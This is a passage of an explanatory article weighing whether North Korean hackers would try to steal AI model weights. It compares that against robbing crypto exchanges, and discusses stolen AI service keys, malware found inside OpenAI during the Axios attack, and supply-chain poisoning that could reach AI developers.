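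But the same hackers could rob another exchange instead. Only a few dozen people at most seem able to carry out such an operation, and spending five months on an AI developer would keep them from a target that might yield billions. Stealing a model's weights would bring in no money by itself, and the theft could fail at the last step, when the hackers have to move 1,000 gigabytes out of the network unnoticed. If they only want to use a good model, they can steal access to one. The security firm Palo Alto Networks has found a grey market in stolen keys to AI services, and some victims were charged millions of dollars before they noticed, according to Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat*.

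The second argument is stronger for now, because robbing exchanges is still so profitable. It would weaken if exchanges became much harder to rob, or if a model could rob them without human help.

The published record fits this. North Korean malware ran inside OpenAI, a leading AI developer, during the Axios attack, but there is no public evidence that the hackers tried to steal the model weights. OpenAI found no sign that the malware had reached the weights, and both Google and Microsoft describe the hackers as mainly after money. However, public evidence is a poor guide to spying. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

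A raid might also begin by accident, because hackers who poison a popular package don't know in advance whose computers they will reach. With Mastra, they collected details of each infected machine, then returned to the valuable ones by hand. In a similar attack, one of those machines could easily belong to an engineer at an AI developer, which would give the hackers access to the company without months of effort.
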